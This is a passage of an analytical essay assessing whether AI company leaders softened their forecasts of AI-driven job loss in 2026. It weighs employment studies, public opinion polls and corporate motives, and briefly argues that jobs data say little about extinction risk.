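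Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that they have not shown AI to be the cause. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data, which overrepresent large firms. Some exposed and unexposed occupations had begun to diverge before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. But the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes expensive borrowing a poor explanation. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where they mostly use it as an aid. AI is probably responsible for some of the gap, but nobody knows how much.

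Other researchers found little effect. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, reported in July that unemployment had not risen faster among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude. He didn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year (*Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar* (Lichtenberg, 2026)). Rogelberg cites the Yale Budget Lab, which found no significant change since ChatGPT's launch in the mix of occupations or in how long people from jobs exposed to AI stay unemployed.

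These results can be reconciled. A graduate who can't find a programming job and works in a café counts as employed. One who has never had a job and is still looking counts as unemployed, but official surveys classify the unemployed by their last occupation, and this graduate has none. Studies of unemployment by occupation can therefore miss a fall in entry-level hiring. The numbers are also small. If young people in exposed jobs made up 3% of all workers, a 19% shortfall among them would equal about 0.6% of total employment.

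The evidence contradicts any claim that mass job loss had already happened by mid-2026. It offers weaker support for Altman's relief, which was about entry-level white-collar jobs, where the signs of harm are clearest.

### Stock listings, a hostile public and honest changes of mind

On 5 May, Lichtenberg asked whether Amodei had learned something or whether gloomy talk had become too damaging. Wildeford, quoted in TIME's *Sam Altman Says AI 'Jobs Apocalypse' He Once Predicted Probably Won't Happen*, thought it hard to say whether industry leaders had changed their forecasts, and suggested public opinion as one reason for Altman's new tone.

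Both companies were preparing to sell shares, but that may not explain their softer tone, since investors may like the idea of software that replaces expensive employees. Public hostility is a clearer reason to sound reassuring. Gizmodo cites an NBC poll in which only 26% of Americans viewed AI positively, and local campaigns were blocking the data centers that AI companies needed. Noahpinion suggests that OpenAI may also have wanted to look friendlier to workers than Anthropic, its main rival.

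Amodei's June essay does not easily fit the view that stock listings alone explain the softer talk. Anthropic had by then filed to go public, yet he again warned of lasting job loss and rejected the idea that AI merely needed "better marketing". The company's policy framework, Anthropic (2026), set out plans for unemployment of about 5%, about 10% and higher. At about 10%, the company would support government rules to slow how quickly firms displace workers, an unusual offer from a company that sells AI to those firms. The difference in audience may explain more than the listing does, since in May Amodei was sitting beside the head of JPMorgan Chase at a briefing on products for banks, and in June he was asking politicians to act.

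By May 2026, a forecaster should have been slightly less worried than a year earlier. Suppose they had initially seen a 50% chance that unemployment would reach 10% within five years, with each year equally likely. After one year in which it didn't, the chance that it would happen in the remaining four is 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. That justifies a modest revision to Amodei's forecast, but none of the executives gave a new probability to compare with it.

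Altman also gave reasons other than the quiet year. According to Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*, he had underestimated how "jagged" AI models would be, meaning very good at some things and poor at others, such as supervising long and complex tasks. An honest change of mind should come with a specific reason like this one. The reason may not hold for long, though, because the length of tasks that models can complete has grown quickly. His observation that companies using AI are hiring is a weaker reason, since a growing company can afford both more software and more staff.

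If the labor market had changed informed people's minds, those with nothing to sell should have become calmer too. The evidence on this is mixed:

- Economists seem to have been moving the other way. An article from April, reprinted as Oman Observer's *Economists once dismissed the AI job threat, but not anymore*, appeared only weeks before the executives softened. Klein still found most economists skeptical of mass joblessness, but people can take a risk more seriously than before and still think it unlikely.
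- Chief executives in general did become calmer. In surveys by the consultancy EY-Parthenon, the share who expected AI investment to cause significant cuts in staff fell from about 46% in January 2025 to 20% in May 2026. Most of them don't sell AI, so this is the best sign of a real change in expectations. But two surveys 16 months apart can't show whether the change came before the AI companies changed their message, and employers have their own reasons not to advertise planned layoffs.

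The companies' plans are another way to check whether their forecasts changed. Before the talk softened, OpenAI had published a policy paper proposing a 32-hour week, so that AI would create leisure instead of unemployment. If its leaders no longer expected much displacement, they should have less reason to make such proposals. If a company reassures the public while still preparing for large job losses, its message has probably changed more than its forecast.

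### The public expected more job losses

Three repeated surveys found that Americans were becoming more worried about jobs.

| Survey | What the figure counts | Earlier | Latest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center | Adults who expect AI to lead to fewer US jobs over 20 years | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| Gallup | Adults who expect AI to reduce US jobs over 10 years | 73% (2025) | 79% (2026) |
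| Quinnipiac | Adults who expect AI to decrease job opportunities | 56% (April 2025) | 70% (March 2026) |

The Pew and Quinnipiac results are unlikely to be due to chance. Gallup's six-point rise also exceeds its margin of error if each survey had more than about 700 respondents. In the poll by Quinnipiac (2026), the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own jobs obsolete also rose, from 21% to 30%.

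The dates limit what these figures can show about the executives' influence. Quinnipiac's second poll came out a month before Altman's post, so its respondents weren't rejecting his reassurance. The order fits the idea that the companies softened their message because the public had become more hostile. Pew's latest survey, on 22–28 June, followed the softer talk, but its previous result was two years old, so expectations of job losses could have peaked in April and eased slightly by June while staying above their 2024 level. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* reported that 53% of Americans had this fear about work in early June.

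The public may also have been responding to evidence. Gallup found the largest rise among adults under 30, from 62% to 75% in a year, and hiring in occupations exposed to AI has suffered most among young workers. But the share also rose from 75% to 84% among people aged 45 to 59, whose employment shows no such gap. They may be worried about their children or have taken the executives' earlier warnings seriously.

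The public and the executives disagree partly because they are talking about different periods. Someone can agree with Altman that AI had eliminated few jobs by May 2026 and still tell Pew that there will be fewer jobs in 2046. It is his 1 May post, about the long term, that most Americans disagree with.

### Why jobs data say little about extinction

An AI system could become dangerous while nearly everyone still has a job. The most feared route to losing control begins with AI automating research inside a few companies, which employ too few people to affect the national unemployment rate. McCrory, who was calm about the labor market, accepted that economic models allow for something like a "singularity" if AI begins to automate innovation. AI could also take most jobs and remain under human control. Low unemployment is therefore weak evidence about extinction risk, with a likelihood ratio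 close to 1.

Altman's point about jagged models is slightly more relevant. A system that can't manage a long project is unlikely to take over the world this year. But that concerns timing, and it is no reason to expect people could control a system without this weakness.

In his June essay, Amodei discussed job losses under economic policy and loss of control under public safety, where he proposed mandatory testing of the most powerful models. He also warned there that serious risks from AI acting on its own "may not be far behind" the cyber risks that had already appeared. His softer remarks about jobs in May therefore did not mean that he had stopped fearing loss of control, which he considers the worst catastrophe.

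Much of the coverage did not distinguish fears about jobs from fears about extinction. Altman had written "jobs doomerism", but others dropped the word "jobs". Axios described layoffs as fresh material for the "doomer" camp, and Huang complained about "doomers" who predict the end of work. In an article about employment, *Tech execs are hoping you forget all that 'AI is going to*, Hoover (2026) wrote that among AI's leaders "doomerism is so out". OpenAI combined the two subjects when it stated that automating everything "would be unfulfilling, and it would be dangerous". It was fair to say in May 2026 that executives were less worried about mass job loss, but nothing they had said about jobs showed that they were less worried about extinction.

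### Verdicts on the turn

The percentages are again judgments about how likely each verdict is to be right.

| Group | Verdict | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's leaders | Public hostility and competition explain the new message better than labor-market evidence does, although Altman probably did lower his short-term forecast | 65% |
| Anthropic's leaders | Amodei changed his emphasis for a few weeks and did not abandon his warning | 85% |
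| Investors | Most of the prominent optimists already held their views and expressed them more loudly | 75% |
| Commentators | An old economic argument got new attention, helped by reassuring jobs figures | 70% |
| Economists | They did not become calmer as a group | 60% |
| The public | People came to expect more job losses, and the softer talk did not reverse this | 90% |

New information could change the verdict on OpenAI more easily than the others. If internal forecasts from early 2026 showed that Altman's staff had cut their estimates of job loss before the polls turned against the industry, an honest change of mind would become the better explanation.
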